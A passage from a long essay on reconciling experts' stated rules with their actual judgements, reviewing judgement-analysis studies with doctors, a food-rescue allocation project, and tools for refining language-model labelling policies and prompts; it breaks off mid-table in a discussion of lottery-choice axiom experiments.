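With about 27 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from cognitive information. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Still, the result agrees with the 1989 review and with Karelaia and Hogarth's later meta-analysis. It also makes sense, because a student who learns that he gives batting averages half the weight still doesn't know whether half is too much, but if he is told the correct weights, he can use them without knowing his old ones.

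Balzer and colleagues also asked the students how understandable and helpful they found the feedback, and the answers did not differ between conditions. So an expert may sincerely say that seeing her weights was illuminating without having learned anything that improves her judgement.

Later experiments suggest that people need only a little task information. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments on tasks where extra feedback had usually failed or done harm. Such feedback could help in these tasks too, provided it let people work out which direction each cue pointed.

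Feedback about oneself may also carry a risk. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi pooled studies of feedback on all sorts of performance and found that it helped on average but made performance worse in more than a third of cases. They proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. The physician might take a bar chart of cue weights as information about the task, since it is hardly a personal criticism, but she might also take it as an accusation that long answers sway her too easily.

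### Programs that let people reset their weights

Hammond also used the lens to study disagreement. His experiments paired people who had learned to weight the same cues differently. The two judged each case separately, discussed it until they reached a joint answer, reconsidered privately, and then saw the correct answer. Berndt Brehmer found that the pairs gave up their conflicting policies over a series of trials but kept disagreeing. They became less consistent as they changed, and by the end this inconsistency accounted for more of their disagreement than differences in policy did. A curator who has just changed her rule may also choose less consistently for a while, and the statistician should not take this as a sign that she didn't mean the change.

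People can also agree on a rule but apply different ones. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes two general practitioners who diagnosed middle-ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. By their stated rules, they should have agreed in 80% of cases, but models fitted to their diagnoses agreed in only 58%. Comparing their stated rules would have led the two doctors to overestimate how much they agreed.

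To help people with such conflicts, Hammond and Brehmer developed an interactive computer program in the early 1970s, first called COGNOGRAPH and later POLICY. It displayed each person's policy graphically and let users compare policies, change them, and see how much of the conflict each change removed. Hammond's colleagues used cognitive feedback in labour negotiations, where the parties judge how desirable a settlement would be and no outcome can prove either side correct. They found that the feedback helped resolve conflict faster.

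A single expert could use the same kind of display to settle a conflict with herself. The physician could drag the bar for length down until answer A overtook answer B, while the program recalculated the rest of her picks. She could then look at the other pairs that had changed and decide whether she liked the results. She would have more information than the baseball students had, because she would see how each weight affects answers she knows how to evaluate.

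### The Denver bullet

The best-known application of social judgment theory began in 1974, when the Denver police decided to replace their handgun ammunition. The police chief wanted a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact and so stop a suspect from shooting back, and would reduce the danger from ricochets. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and the public hearings turned into arguments about which bullet was better.

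Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that the disputants were confusing a question of value with a question of fact. Officials and citizens should decide what a police bullet ought to accomplish, and ballistics experts should determine what a particular bullet does to a body. In the hearings, politicians were judging ballistics while ballistics experts were judging public policy.

So the researchers dealt with the questions separately. They learned from the policy makers that three things mattered: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each of these. Finally, they combined the ratings, giving each dimension equal weight. This led them to a bullet that neither side had backed, and the police and the city council both accepted it.

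The separation helped much more than the weights did. According to Hammond and Adelman, the bullet they recommended had more stopping effectiveness than the one the police were using, and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. A bullet that is better on all three beats the old one under any set of positive weights, so on that comparison the council did not have to decide how many injuries a gain in stopping effectiveness was worth. The physician can't always expect an option that is better on everything, since A is more accurate than B but B is longer.

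She also does both of the jobs described in the Denver story. When she prefers B, she may be making a technical judgement that B is nearly as accurate as A, or a value judgement that B's length makes up for the difference in accuracy. If a colleague scores the answers for accuracy and she supplies only the weights, the two judgements are made separately.

### Trials with doctors

Kirwan and colleagues report a small trial that compared cognitive feedback with ordinary discussion. Two clinicians wanted to coordinate which patients to admit to an international study of rheumatoid arthritis. They judged 90 paper patients, and their judgements correlated at 0.63. After an hour of discussing their decisions, they judged 30 more, and the correlation was 0.64. The researchers then showed them graphs of both their policies. After discussing these for another hour, the clinicians judged another 60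 patients, and the correlation rose to 0.76.

Kirwan and colleagues take this to confirm that showing people their policies can improve agreement where discussion fails. The evidence is weak because the study had only one pair of doctors and no comparison group, and the doctors had a second hour of discussion along with the graphs. With so few paper patients, the rise from 0.64 to 0.76 is only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

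The next test took place in an ordinary hospital clinic. Kirwan and Currey (1988), in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, followed three rheumatologists as they assessed the severity of their outpatients' arthritis. During three months without feedback, the doctors' pooled agreement (r²) was 0.62. For the next three months, the researchers displayed all three doctors' policies in the clinic rooms, and a computer predicted how each doctor would rate each patient. Agreement rose to 0.92. By the end, all three relied mainly on the articular index, a score based on examining the joints.

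This is a much larger change, and the judgements concerned real patients. But the doctors could see their colleagues' predicted ratings as they worked, so they may simply have moved towards them. The researchers measured agreement while the doctors were still receiving feedback, so it is unclear whether it would have lasted after the feedback stopped. Agreement also does not show that the doctors had become more accurate. At a meeting in 2002, Kirwan said that cognitive feedback had done a lot to identify and reduce disagreements, but that his research had mattered mainly because it encouraged rheumatologists to develop international standards for assessing the disease.

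Robert Wigton and his colleagues taught diagnosis, where an independent test can often supply the correct weights. In one study, medical students who compared their own policies with an expert's learned the expert's rule faster than students who were told only whether each diagnosis was right. In another, physicians at a student health service learned the best policy for diagnosing streptococcal throat infections. Their diagnoses improved significantly, and Kirwan and colleagues report that the improvement persisted in the physicians' clinical practice after the experiment. This is the clearest case among the trials described here of cognitive feedback having a lasting effect on accuracy, and the physicians had received task information as well as their own weights.

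Wigton's group also showed why an expert's weights are a doubtful substitute for correct ones. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, they derived the correct weights from X-ray images of the patients' arteries. Heart rate was the most important cue, but the doctors gave it the least weight. The faculty members' policies varied as much as the students'.

The largest trials tried to change what general practitioners prescribed. In the Drug Education Project, which ran in five European countries, groups of doctors met to discuss feedback on their actual prescriptions and their answers to written cases. Some groups discussed asthma and others urinary infections, and each set of groups served as the control for the other. Lagerløv (2001), in *Drug prescribing data used in the assessment of general practitioners’ treatment*, reports that Dutch doctors gave significantly more of their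 asthma patients inhaled steroids afterwards, but doctors in Norway, Sweden and Slovakia did not. For urinary infections, Dutch and Norwegian doctors prescribed shorter courses of antibiotics. Swedish doctors did not, but they prescribed less of one class of drug, as the project had advised.

At the 2002 meeting where Kirwan spoke, Petra Denig, one of the project's researchers, grouped the results by type of feedback. Asthma treatment had improved in the Netherlands, where doctors received task information, but if anything had got worse in Norway and Sweden, where they did not. For urinary infections, the Norwegians and Swedes had improved without task information. The asthma results fit the baseball experiment, but the project had not assigned types of feedback at random, and the countries differed in many other ways. Lagerløv also says that doctors discussed their feedback in relation to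 treatment guidelines, which are a kind of task information.

The Norwegian arm contains the study most like a confrontation. Lagerlov, Loeb and colleagues (2000), in *Improving doctors' prescribing behaviour through reflection on guidelines and prescription feedback*, randomized 199 general practitioners in 32 groups. Each group read the national guidelines and agreed on its own criteria for good treatment. Each doctor then learned what proportion of his own prescriptions from the previous year met those criteria.

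The Norwegian doctors' rule differed slightly from the official one. The project counted any asthma patient on inhaled steroids as acceptably treated, but the doctors judged some of those treatments unacceptable because of the doses. The researchers compared prescriptions from the full year before the meetings with those from the year after, and found a significant improvement by the measure the doctors had helped to develop, but not by the project's. This is encouraging if we hope experts will move towards a rule they have endorsed, although using two measures gave the researchers two chances of finding an improvement. The doctors had also reached their criteria in front of colleagues, with the guidelines at hand, so these might have changed their behaviour as well as the feedback.

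Feedback on its own looks less promising. *Detailed postal feedback about prescribing to asthma patients* (Søndergaard, Andersen and colleagues, 2002) reports a randomized trial of 292 general practitioners in one Danish county. The researchers posted some of them detailed information about their own prescribing, with a statement of the guidelines, but asked none of the doctors to state or discuss a rule. The detailed feedback had no more effect than a summary of overall prescribing patterns.

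Kirwan and colleagues report that general practitioners' reactions to judgement analysis ranged from full acceptance to irritated dismissal of the methods as artificial. One centre that had asked to take part asked to be dissociated from the study when the analysis revealed large differences in how its doctors diagnosed and prescribed. Several doctors in another practice felt that they had changed their policies after seeing their colleagues', but nobody checked whether they had.

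### When no answer is correct

In his later work Hammond distinguished two standards for judgement, *correspondence* (agreement with the facts) and *coherence* (internal consistency). The baseball students were trying to improve the correspondence of their judgements. A curator whose picks break her stated rule has a coherence problem, as Savage did, and she can fix it by changing either the picks or the rule.

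The lens model equation still works if the stated rule takes the place of the criterion. The rule is an exact weighted sum of the cues, so Rₑ is 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and what remains is:

correlation between her judgements and her stated rule = G × Rₛ

For the physician, G is 0.77. If Rₛ is 0.90, her ratings will correlate with her stated rule at 0.69. For the 89 rheumatologists, stated policies explained 39% of the variation in their judgements and fitted policies explained 73%. If we treat these averages as though they described one doctor, their square roots give a correlation of 0.62 with the stated policy and an Rₛ of 0.85. Dividing the first by the second gives a G of about 0.73, slightly below the physician's.

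But G now measures only how well the physician's rule matches her picks. The weights of 60%, 30% and 10% were correct for pneumonia because they predicted what happened to the patients, but for medical answers they are only what the physician wrote down. From a low G, the statistician can tell that the rule and the picks differ, but not whether the rule is the mistake.

The discouraging results on cognitive information don't straightforwardly apply here either. Seeing their own weights didn't help the baseball students because they had no idea what the weights should have been. The physician has at least a rough idea of what hers should be. If she learns that she gives length 45% of the weight, she can object that this is far too much, or remember that long answers usually list the warning signs. The Norwegian doctors could use information about their own prescribing in a similar way, because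 they had already said what they considered good prescribing.

Task information, the most useful kind in the experiments, is harder to provide here because nobody can look up the correct weight for length. An engineer might show the physician a senior colleague's weights instead, and the rheumatologists' experience suggests that she might well move towards them. That would be a success if the aim were a consistent training set, but if the aim were to find out what she wants, the engineer would have replaced part of her answer with the colleague's.

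Facts can still help her set her weights. For example, she might give length a high weight because she believes that patients understand longer explanations better. Researchers can test that belief, and if patients understand the shorter answers better, she has a good reason to change the weight. The Denver researchers would call the effect of length on understanding a technical question. But she has to decide for herself how much a patient's understanding should count against a small loss of accuracy, because that is a question of value.

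Making an expert's judgements more consistent can also help when there is no correct answer to compare them with, though less than it may seem. Kirwan and colleagues describe a drug trial in which four physicians rated 56 patients' overall benefit from 0 to 3. The average was 1.92 for patients on the drug and 1.05 for those on placebo. When the researchers replaced each rating with the one that the physician's fitted policy implied, the drug's average rose to 2.03 and the placebo's stayed the same, so the difference became slightly clearer. An engineer could clean up a curator's ratings in the same way, but the method treats everything outside the fitted policy as noise. If the curator is a physician who sometimes marks an answer down because it omits a dangerous drug interaction, and the model has no cue for that, the engineer will erase one of her best judgements.

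Showing the physician particular cases as well as weights may help. Denig found that doctors understood graphs of their policies more easily when they could compare them interactively, and she discussed using critical cases to strengthen the effect of feedback. The physician is much more likely to have a settled opinion about whether a patient should receive answer A or answer B than about whether length deserves 10% or 20%.

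## Systems that ask curators to decide between their rules and their labels

Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have been showing experts the cases on which their rules fail. An expert then dictated if-then rules to a programmer, who built them into an "expert system". Today she is more likely to write a page of plain English for a language model to apply. When the rules and her judgement of a case disagree, either could be wrong, but many of these systems let her correct only the rules.

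### Two early designs

Peter Politakis and Sholom Weiss built SEEK to help rheumatologists refine their rules for diagnosing connective tissue diseases, such as lupus. A specialist supplied the rules, which listed the major and minor findings needed for a definite, probable or possible diagnosis. She also supplied a file of patients with the diagnosis she considered correct for each. SEEK applied the rules to every patient, showed her the cases where the rules disagreed with her diagnosis, and looked for a pattern in them. For example, if many patients fell one minor finding short of the correct diagnosis, it would suggest requiring one fewer. She could try the change, see how many diagnoses it corrected and how many it made wrong, and then keep or reject it.

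Leaving the decision to her made sense, because a change can improve the score and still be medically wrong. But SEEK assumed the diagnoses on file were correct. Given our physician's weights and picks, a program like it would look for weights that ranked B above A, and would never suggest that she should have picked A.

Paul Compton had worked on an expert system in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests, and its rules needed constant amendment as new cases arrived. He and Bob Jansen concluded that experts justify their judgments rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context, including the case in front of them and the alternatives they have in mind. A rule that an expert sincerely gives in one context may therefore fail in another.

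The *ripple-down rules* method stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When the system reaches a wrong conclusion about a new case, the expert supplies the right one. The system then shows her the new case beside the old one and prompts her to name the features that distinguish them. Those features define an exception, which applies only to cases that the old rule would otherwise have decided.

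Suppose the physician wrote "prefer the more accurate answer" while comparing two answers about hay fever, but later prefers the less accurate of two answers about chest pain. Asked how the two cases differ, she says that chest pain may be an emergency and that only the answer she preferred lists the warning signs. The system adds this as an exception to her rule, and the hay fever answers keep their ranking. She can explain this difference more easily than she can say how much length should count, and her explanation may sort future cases well even if she only thought of it when asked. But this method, too, assumes that she is right about the new case. If she preferred the chest pain answer because she was tired, she could probably still find some difference between the cases, and the system would turn it into a rule.

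### A food charity with two models of each person

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers used to choose a recipient for every donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly, but somebody had to decide how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how such questions were put to 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, recipient organizations and volunteers.

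Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices, each between two randomly generated recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, poverty, income, access to food, size and how much they had recently received. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, much as the statistician did with the physician's picks.

In the second session, participants wrote an explicit scoring rule, giving points for each factor. They tried the rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then made another 50 to 100 choices so that the researchers could refit their learned models.

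The confrontation took place in the third session. After participants had answered 50 new pairs, a researcher showed them graphs of both models, labelled only Model X and Model Y, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. For each of these pairs, the researcher worked out on paper how the two models had scored the recipients. Participants then chose the model that best represented their thinking, and learned which model was which only after choosing.

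Fifteen people completed all the sessions. Ten chose the model fitted to their choices and five chose the rule they had written.

Lee and colleagues report that many participants chose the learned model because they had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the factors with more nuance, or preferred its straight lines to the steps in their own rules. Four of the five who chose their written rule found that it better weighed what mattered to them and ignored what did not. A learned model might, for instance, award more and more points to larger organizations when the participant thought size should not count that way.

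The fifth, who directed a shelter and food pantry, chose his rule even though it had matched only 76% of his new choices and his learned model had matched 90%. He trusted neither his answers to the pairs nor a model built from them, because he believed that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

The ten-to-five vote is weaker evidence for learning from choices than it looks, because many participants had refitted their learned model after writing their rule. They were therefore comparing a newer statement of their views with an older one. A fairer test would have had half of them write the rule last. The anonymous labels also may not have hidden which graph was which, since a participant who remembered awarding points in steps could recognize the stepped graph.

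The two models also predicted people's choices about equally well. For the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the fresh choices and the written rules matched 78%. The gap between the rheumatologists' stated and fitted policies was much larger, although researchers measured it differently. The charity's gap may be smaller partly because its participants had already made dozens of choices before they wrote their rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones, decided while writing the rule that size should not matter, and then used the next set of pairs to test that decision. The rule had therefore already influenced this volunteer's choices when the researchers refitted the model.

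For three of the volunteers, the written rule predicted new choices better than the learned model did. In the most extreme case, the rule matched 80% of the volunteer's new choices, while the model trained on her early choices matched 56%, hardly better than chance. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models did badly when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

Lee and colleagues warn that the way people are asked for their beliefs may influence the beliefs they express. Many participants said that choosing between pairs felt emotional because they thought of real organizations. One of them said writing a scoring rule felt "robotic", and another found it easier because it took the emotion out. The researchers suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, and comparing pairs what they think is practical.

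One member of the charity's staff illustrates the difficulty. The pairs reminded her of her daily work, so her learned model emphasized travel time, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She liked the rule because it pushed her beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her choice may have reflected her considered view or a dispatcher's habit. The charity wanted an algorithm partly because convenience had determined who got the food.

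The final algorithm ranked recipients by a weighted vote of all 23 participants' models. In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, it distributed food more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poorer areas, and reduced the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the dispatchers and with random allocation, but not with an algorithm built from the models that participants had rejected, so the results don't show that participants chose the right models of themselves.

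### Checking labels against a written policy

A language model can apply a rule that nobody has turned into weights, so looking for conflicts takes much less work. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts write a guideline about what a platform allows and label a small number of examples according to it. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, and clarify the guideline where it was ambiguous. They repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied. OpenAI claims that this shortens the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

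The procedure updates only the guideline. OpenAI does not mention that an expert might look at a disagreement and realize she mislabelled the example. If experts keep clarifying the guideline until GPT-4 reproduces all their labels, they will write some of their own mistakes into the policy. Suppose our physician clicks the wrong button and marks a padded, inaccurate answer as the better one. GPT-4, applying her guideline, picks the other. If she assumes the guideline is unclear, she may add a sentence about the value of thorough answers, which GPT-4 will then apply to every later answer. The labelling system in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* also revises the instructions to fit the labels.

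### Criteria that change during grading

Experts sometimes change their minds about a criterion because of the examples they are grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw this when they tested a tool called EvalGen with nine people who build products with language models (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

EvalGen helps a developer write automatic tests for a model's output. She writes criteria in plain words or accepts suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4 then produces several candidate tests for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that best matches her grades. A report card shows how often the tests fail outputs she disliked and how often they fail outputs she liked. She can revise her grades, edit or delete criteria, or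 start again.

The participants worked on a prompt that extracted up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. As they graded the outputs, they kept changing their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was trying to decide what to do about hashtags.

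Grades can also be unreliable evidence of what someone wants. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A model fitted to those grades would learn a standard that the participant no longer held. If graders instead follow each new standard, their new grades will contradict the old ones unless they go back and change them, as several participants did.

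Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. Their study can't really establish this, because each person had up to 40 minutes with the tool and most worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Someone who has never had to extract names from tweets will work out what she wants as she goes along. A physician who has spent twenty years explaining drug interactions may have much less left to work out. But she has probably never had to compare several thousand machine-written explanations, so she may have no view about the faults peculiar to them.

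The participants may have relaxed "every" to "most" because they learned that their first rule was too strict, or because they got used to mediocre outputs. In the second case, a curator's verdict on the same conflict could depend on whether she sees it before or after a few dozen poor answers. An engineer can test this by giving two groups of curators the same contested pairs, one group after a run of good answers and the other after a run of bad ones.

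### Finding ambiguous wording first

A model that misreads a curator's rule will disagree with her labels even where she followed the rule. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find unclear wording in a policy before anyone labels examples by hand. They wanted to train a small model to apply any written content policy, strict or permissive, so they needed policies clear enough that independent readers would label the same posts the same way.

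Their method, *binocular labelling*, works as follows:

1. Someone drafts a policy, for example on hate speech.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words, keeping the meaning the same, and a person tidies up the result.
3. An automatic labelling system labels the same posts twice, once under each wording.
4. Reviewers set aside the posts that received the same label both times and examine the rest. For each, they decide which label is the more faithful reading of the original draft.
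5. They revise the draft to remove the ambiguity and start again, until the two sets of labels agree closely enough.

"Closely enough" means an F1 score above 0.9, where the score is twice the number of posts flagged under both wordings, divided by the total number of flags. If each wording flags 100 of 1,000 posts, with 90 in common, the score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 100) = 0.9, and the reviewers have 20 mismatches to read instead of 1,000 posts.

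Nobody looks closely at the other 980, so the method will miss a misreading that persists when the policy is reworded. If the physician's policy requires "complete" answers and the rewritten version requires "thorough" ones, the labelling system may take both words to mean "long". It will then choose the padded answer both times, and the reviewers will never see the pair. The physician's own choices would reveal the problem, but binocular labelling does not use them.

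Reviewers also judge each label by the text of the policy, whether or not they like the result. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy's decisions are wise doesn't matter for training, as long as the policy is clear. That is reasonable for a model meant to follow any policy it receives. But a curator who is trying to write down what she wants can also use as evidence her discomfort when the policy gives a clear answer that she thinks is wrong.

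Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that highly subjective categories may never reach the required agreement, but they suggest that the requirement usefully forces people to spell out their criteria. People might also meet the requirement by replacing a criterion they care about with one that is easier to state. For example, "no more than 300 words" would pass the test much more easily than "no padding", but the physician might not want a word limit.

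### Testing a reason before making it a rule

Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe a system that starts from the user's reactions to particular outputs. The user supplies instructions for a language model, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot that should answer only questions about finance. The system generates customer questions that the instructions may not cover properly and shows her the chatbot's response to each, which she marks as correct or incorrect.

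In one example, a customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because the question is about employment. The system's user marks the refusal as incorrect, and the system asks her why, offering two possible reasons and a space for her own. She might say that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with a job. The system then generates three similar questions and asks her to label the responses to them. If her reason fits her labels, the system suggests a new line for the instructions, which she can accept, edit or reject. If it doesn't, she can make the reason more specific.

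Once the curator changes the instructions, the system runs the new version on every example she has labelled so far and shows the old and new responses side by side. Ripple-down rules kept old cases for much the same purpose, but the structure of their exceptions protected the old conclusions. A new sentence in a prompt can change a language model's behaviour on any case, so the curator has to compare the responses herself.

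The test with similar questions is the most useful part of the design for a curator. The physician can say that she picked B because it lists the warning signs, and immediately see three more pairs in which the longer answer lists them. If she picks the longer answer each time, her stated reason correctly predicts her choices, but so would a simple preference for longer answers. To distinguish the two, she also needs pairs in which only the shorter answer lists the warning signs.

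As Lee and Kahng describe it, the system does not try to generate such contrasts at this step. It instructs the language model to invent similar questions that preserve whatever triggered the failure and do not widen the scope. These questions are good for checking whether the failure recurs, but poor for finding where the new rule should stop. A rule such as "always answer questions about credit scores" would pass if all three questions were innocent, although a bank would not want its chatbot to help someone falsify a credit history. The user may still come across that case later, when the system looks for weaknesses in the revised instructions.

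Lee and Kahng used four simulated users with different views on moderating online comments to test how well the system finds problem cases. One user objected to any profanity or insult, and another tolerated harsh language but not threats. About 64% of the cases the system generated were real failures by the simulated user's standards, compared with 50% for a method that only tried to make the model fail and 3% for one that generated typical comments. The system's cases exposed a failure for at least one of the four users 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the method that only tried to make the model fail.

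These simulated users follow fixed if-then rules, so their labels never contradict their policies and their criteria never drift. The experiment shows that the system can find places where a model departs from a settled policy, but it did not test what happens when a person has no settled policy, or when she mislabels a case and then has to explain why.

Lee and Kahng also ran a study with 16 people, who wrote more detailed instructions and built larger sets of examples with this system than with a simpler one. The participants were more satisfied with it, and Lee and Kahng report that the model's behaviour matched their intentions better. But the system suggests cases, reasons and revisions at every step, so a user who accepts them all will end up with detailed instructions even if they don't describe what she originally wanted. To check, an engineer could have her label new examples some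 weeks later without seeing the instructions, then compare her labels with them.

### Questions, dismissals and contradictory rules

A curator who sees a conflict may not be ready to give a verdict. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes a system that turns people's preferences about access into policies and flags problems for users to respond to. A problem may be missing information, two policies that contradict each other, or an invented scenario that tests where a policy ends. A language model sorts each reply into an attempt to fix the problem, a question about it, or a correction saying that the problem is irrelevant. Its instructions tell it to go by what the user said, not to assume her intent, and to dismiss a problem only if she explicitly rejects it.

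The same distinctions would help interpret the physician's responses. If she responds to A and B by asking how the statistician measured length, she has not yet decided anything, and the system should not change her weights. If she says that no patient would ask that question, she has rejected the case without defending either her rule or her pick.

A written rule can also contradict itself. *Policy Central* (2026) describes software that compares sections of police policy and reports a conflict when nobody could follow both. It distinguishes conflicts from duplicates, where a department can delete one copy, and from related sections that the department needs to keep. The software does not compare policies with officers' decisions, but a curator would benefit from a similar check on her criteria. If the physician's guideline requires every answer to list all drug interactions and also to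 stay under 100 words, every possible answer will break it for some drugs. It would make no sense to ask her to choose between the guideline and her pick until she had decided which requirement should take priority.

### Telling a misreading from a conflict

When a language model applies a curator's rule and disagrees with her label, the engineer knows only that the model's reading of the rule differs from the curator's judgement. For example, two participants in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags. One did not want the name Nike extracted at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which checked the output for the # character. The test matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and grading more outputs could not have helped because all the candidate tests used the same interpretation.

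The first participant's grades were consistent with the rule as that participant understood it. An engineer would have been wrong to present the two as conflicting and demand a choice between them, because the participant only needed to write the rule out more fully.

Such mistakes may be common. Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen on product descriptions that two of them had already graded. The chosen tests failed 73% of the bad descriptions, but they also failed 39% of the good ones. Anyone who treated every failed description as a conflict in the developer's standards would have sent her many that failed because of the tool's mistakes.

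The engineer can rule out some explanations before he asks the curator to decide between her rule and her label. He can reword the rule several times, as Chakrabarti and colleagues do, and see whether the model's answer changes. He can give the rule and the case to a few of her colleagues, without her label, and ask what the rule implies. He can also show her the case again after a delay, without her first answer.

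| Source of the disagreement | What the checks would show | What needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a clear rule | Colleagues agree that the rule supports her label | The model, or the way it receives the rule |
| The rule is ambiguous | The model's answer changes with the wording, or colleagues disagree about what the rule implies | The wording of the rule |
| The curator made a slip | She gives the other label when she sees the case again | The label |
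| The rule conflicts with her judgement | The model and her colleagues agree on what the rule implies, and she repeats her label | The rule, the label, both or neither, as she decides |

The checks can mislead. Colleagues who share the physician's training may read into her rule something she never wrote, and conclude that the model misread it. The model can also misinterpret several wordings in the same way, as it might with "complete" and "thorough". The categories can also overlap. Shankar and colleagues point out that the hashtag problem was partly a case of criteria drift, because the first participant fully worked out the criterion only after grading several outputs. Before then, that participant might not have been able to give the engineer a complete answer.

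Suppose the model picks A under every wording of the physician's rule, two colleagues agree that the rule implies A, and the physician picks B again a week later. The engineer now has good reason to ask her about the pair. He should show her both her own pick and the pick her rule implies, and let her change either, both or neither. If he shows her only a box for editing the rule, he will not find out whether she would rather have changed her pick.

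## What people change when a conflict is put to them

An engineer who lets the physician change her rule, her pick, both or neither will want to know what people usually do. Economists and psychologists have studied this in controlled experiments on choice under risk. In these experiments, the rule is an axiom like Savage's, and the subject chooses between lotteries in ways that may break it. The experimenter can work out exactly what the axiom implies, so there is no risk that a model has misread it. Most of the subjects were students or people recruited online rather than experts. The subjects of Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1968 study were business executives, but they were not experts on axioms.

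### Arguing with the subjects

MacCrimmon gave the executives decisions in which people tend to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their choices. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. Transitivity requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. But an executive talking with a decision theorist has reasons to agree besides finding transitivity compelling.

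In a more even-handed test in 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects make hypothetical choices in problems that included Allais's, then read arguments for and against what they had chosen. For Savage's gambles, the argument for the axiom would be his point about tickets 12 to 100, and the argument against it would be the appeal of a guaranteed fortune. Few subjects changed their choices.

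An experiment with 29 subjects and imaginary money can't settle much. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it in 2024 with many more subjects and real payments, and published further evidence in 2025. Bayle and colleagues report that violations persisted even after subjects had read Savage's arguments for the axiom.

### Letting people endorse the rule first

In these studies the axiom comes from the experimenter. A subject who never held it doesn't contradict herself by breaking it, so she may have no conflict to resolve. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any lotteries. Besides transitivity, they used five:

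- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an option that she didn't choose should not change her choice. Suppose someone can have a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7, and takes the chance of $10. She should not switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 lottery disappears.
- *First-order stochastic dominance*: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount, she should take it. A 60% chance of $10 beats a 50% chance of $10.
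- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not change her choice. Someone who prefers a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15 should also prefer a 25% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $15, because the new pair is only a one-in-four chance of playing the old one.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both with something else should not change her choice. Savage broke this axiom at lunch, since his two pairs of gambles differed only in what tickets 12 to 100 paid.
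- *Consistency*: someone who chooses A over B should do so again when the same question comes back.

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave subjects a financial stake in which rules they endorsed. Each subject saw a diagram of the rule, with coloured circles for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to have the rule applied to her choices or to choose for herself. If she endorsed transitivity, and later preferred A to B and B to C, she might receive A without being asked to choose between A and C. To identify people who would endorse anything, the researchers included six meaningless rules and the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, she would have received C.

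Subjects endorsed the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices among lotteries taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the axioms. Endorsing an axiom did not make subjects more likely to obey it. Endorsers broke the axiom in 30% of the cases that tested it and other subjects in 24%, a difference that could easily be chance.

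The screen then showed each subject an axiom she had endorsed beside the choices that broke it, with a note on the choices the axiom implied instead. She could drop the axiom, change her choices, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what subjects did about their 468 violations. The last column covers another 124 violations, in which subjects had endorsed the opposite of an axiom and then broken that opposite rule. It gives the share in which they changed their choices to fit the opposite rule.

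| Axiom | Violations | Left standing | Axiom dropped | Choices changed to fit the axiom | Choices changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% |
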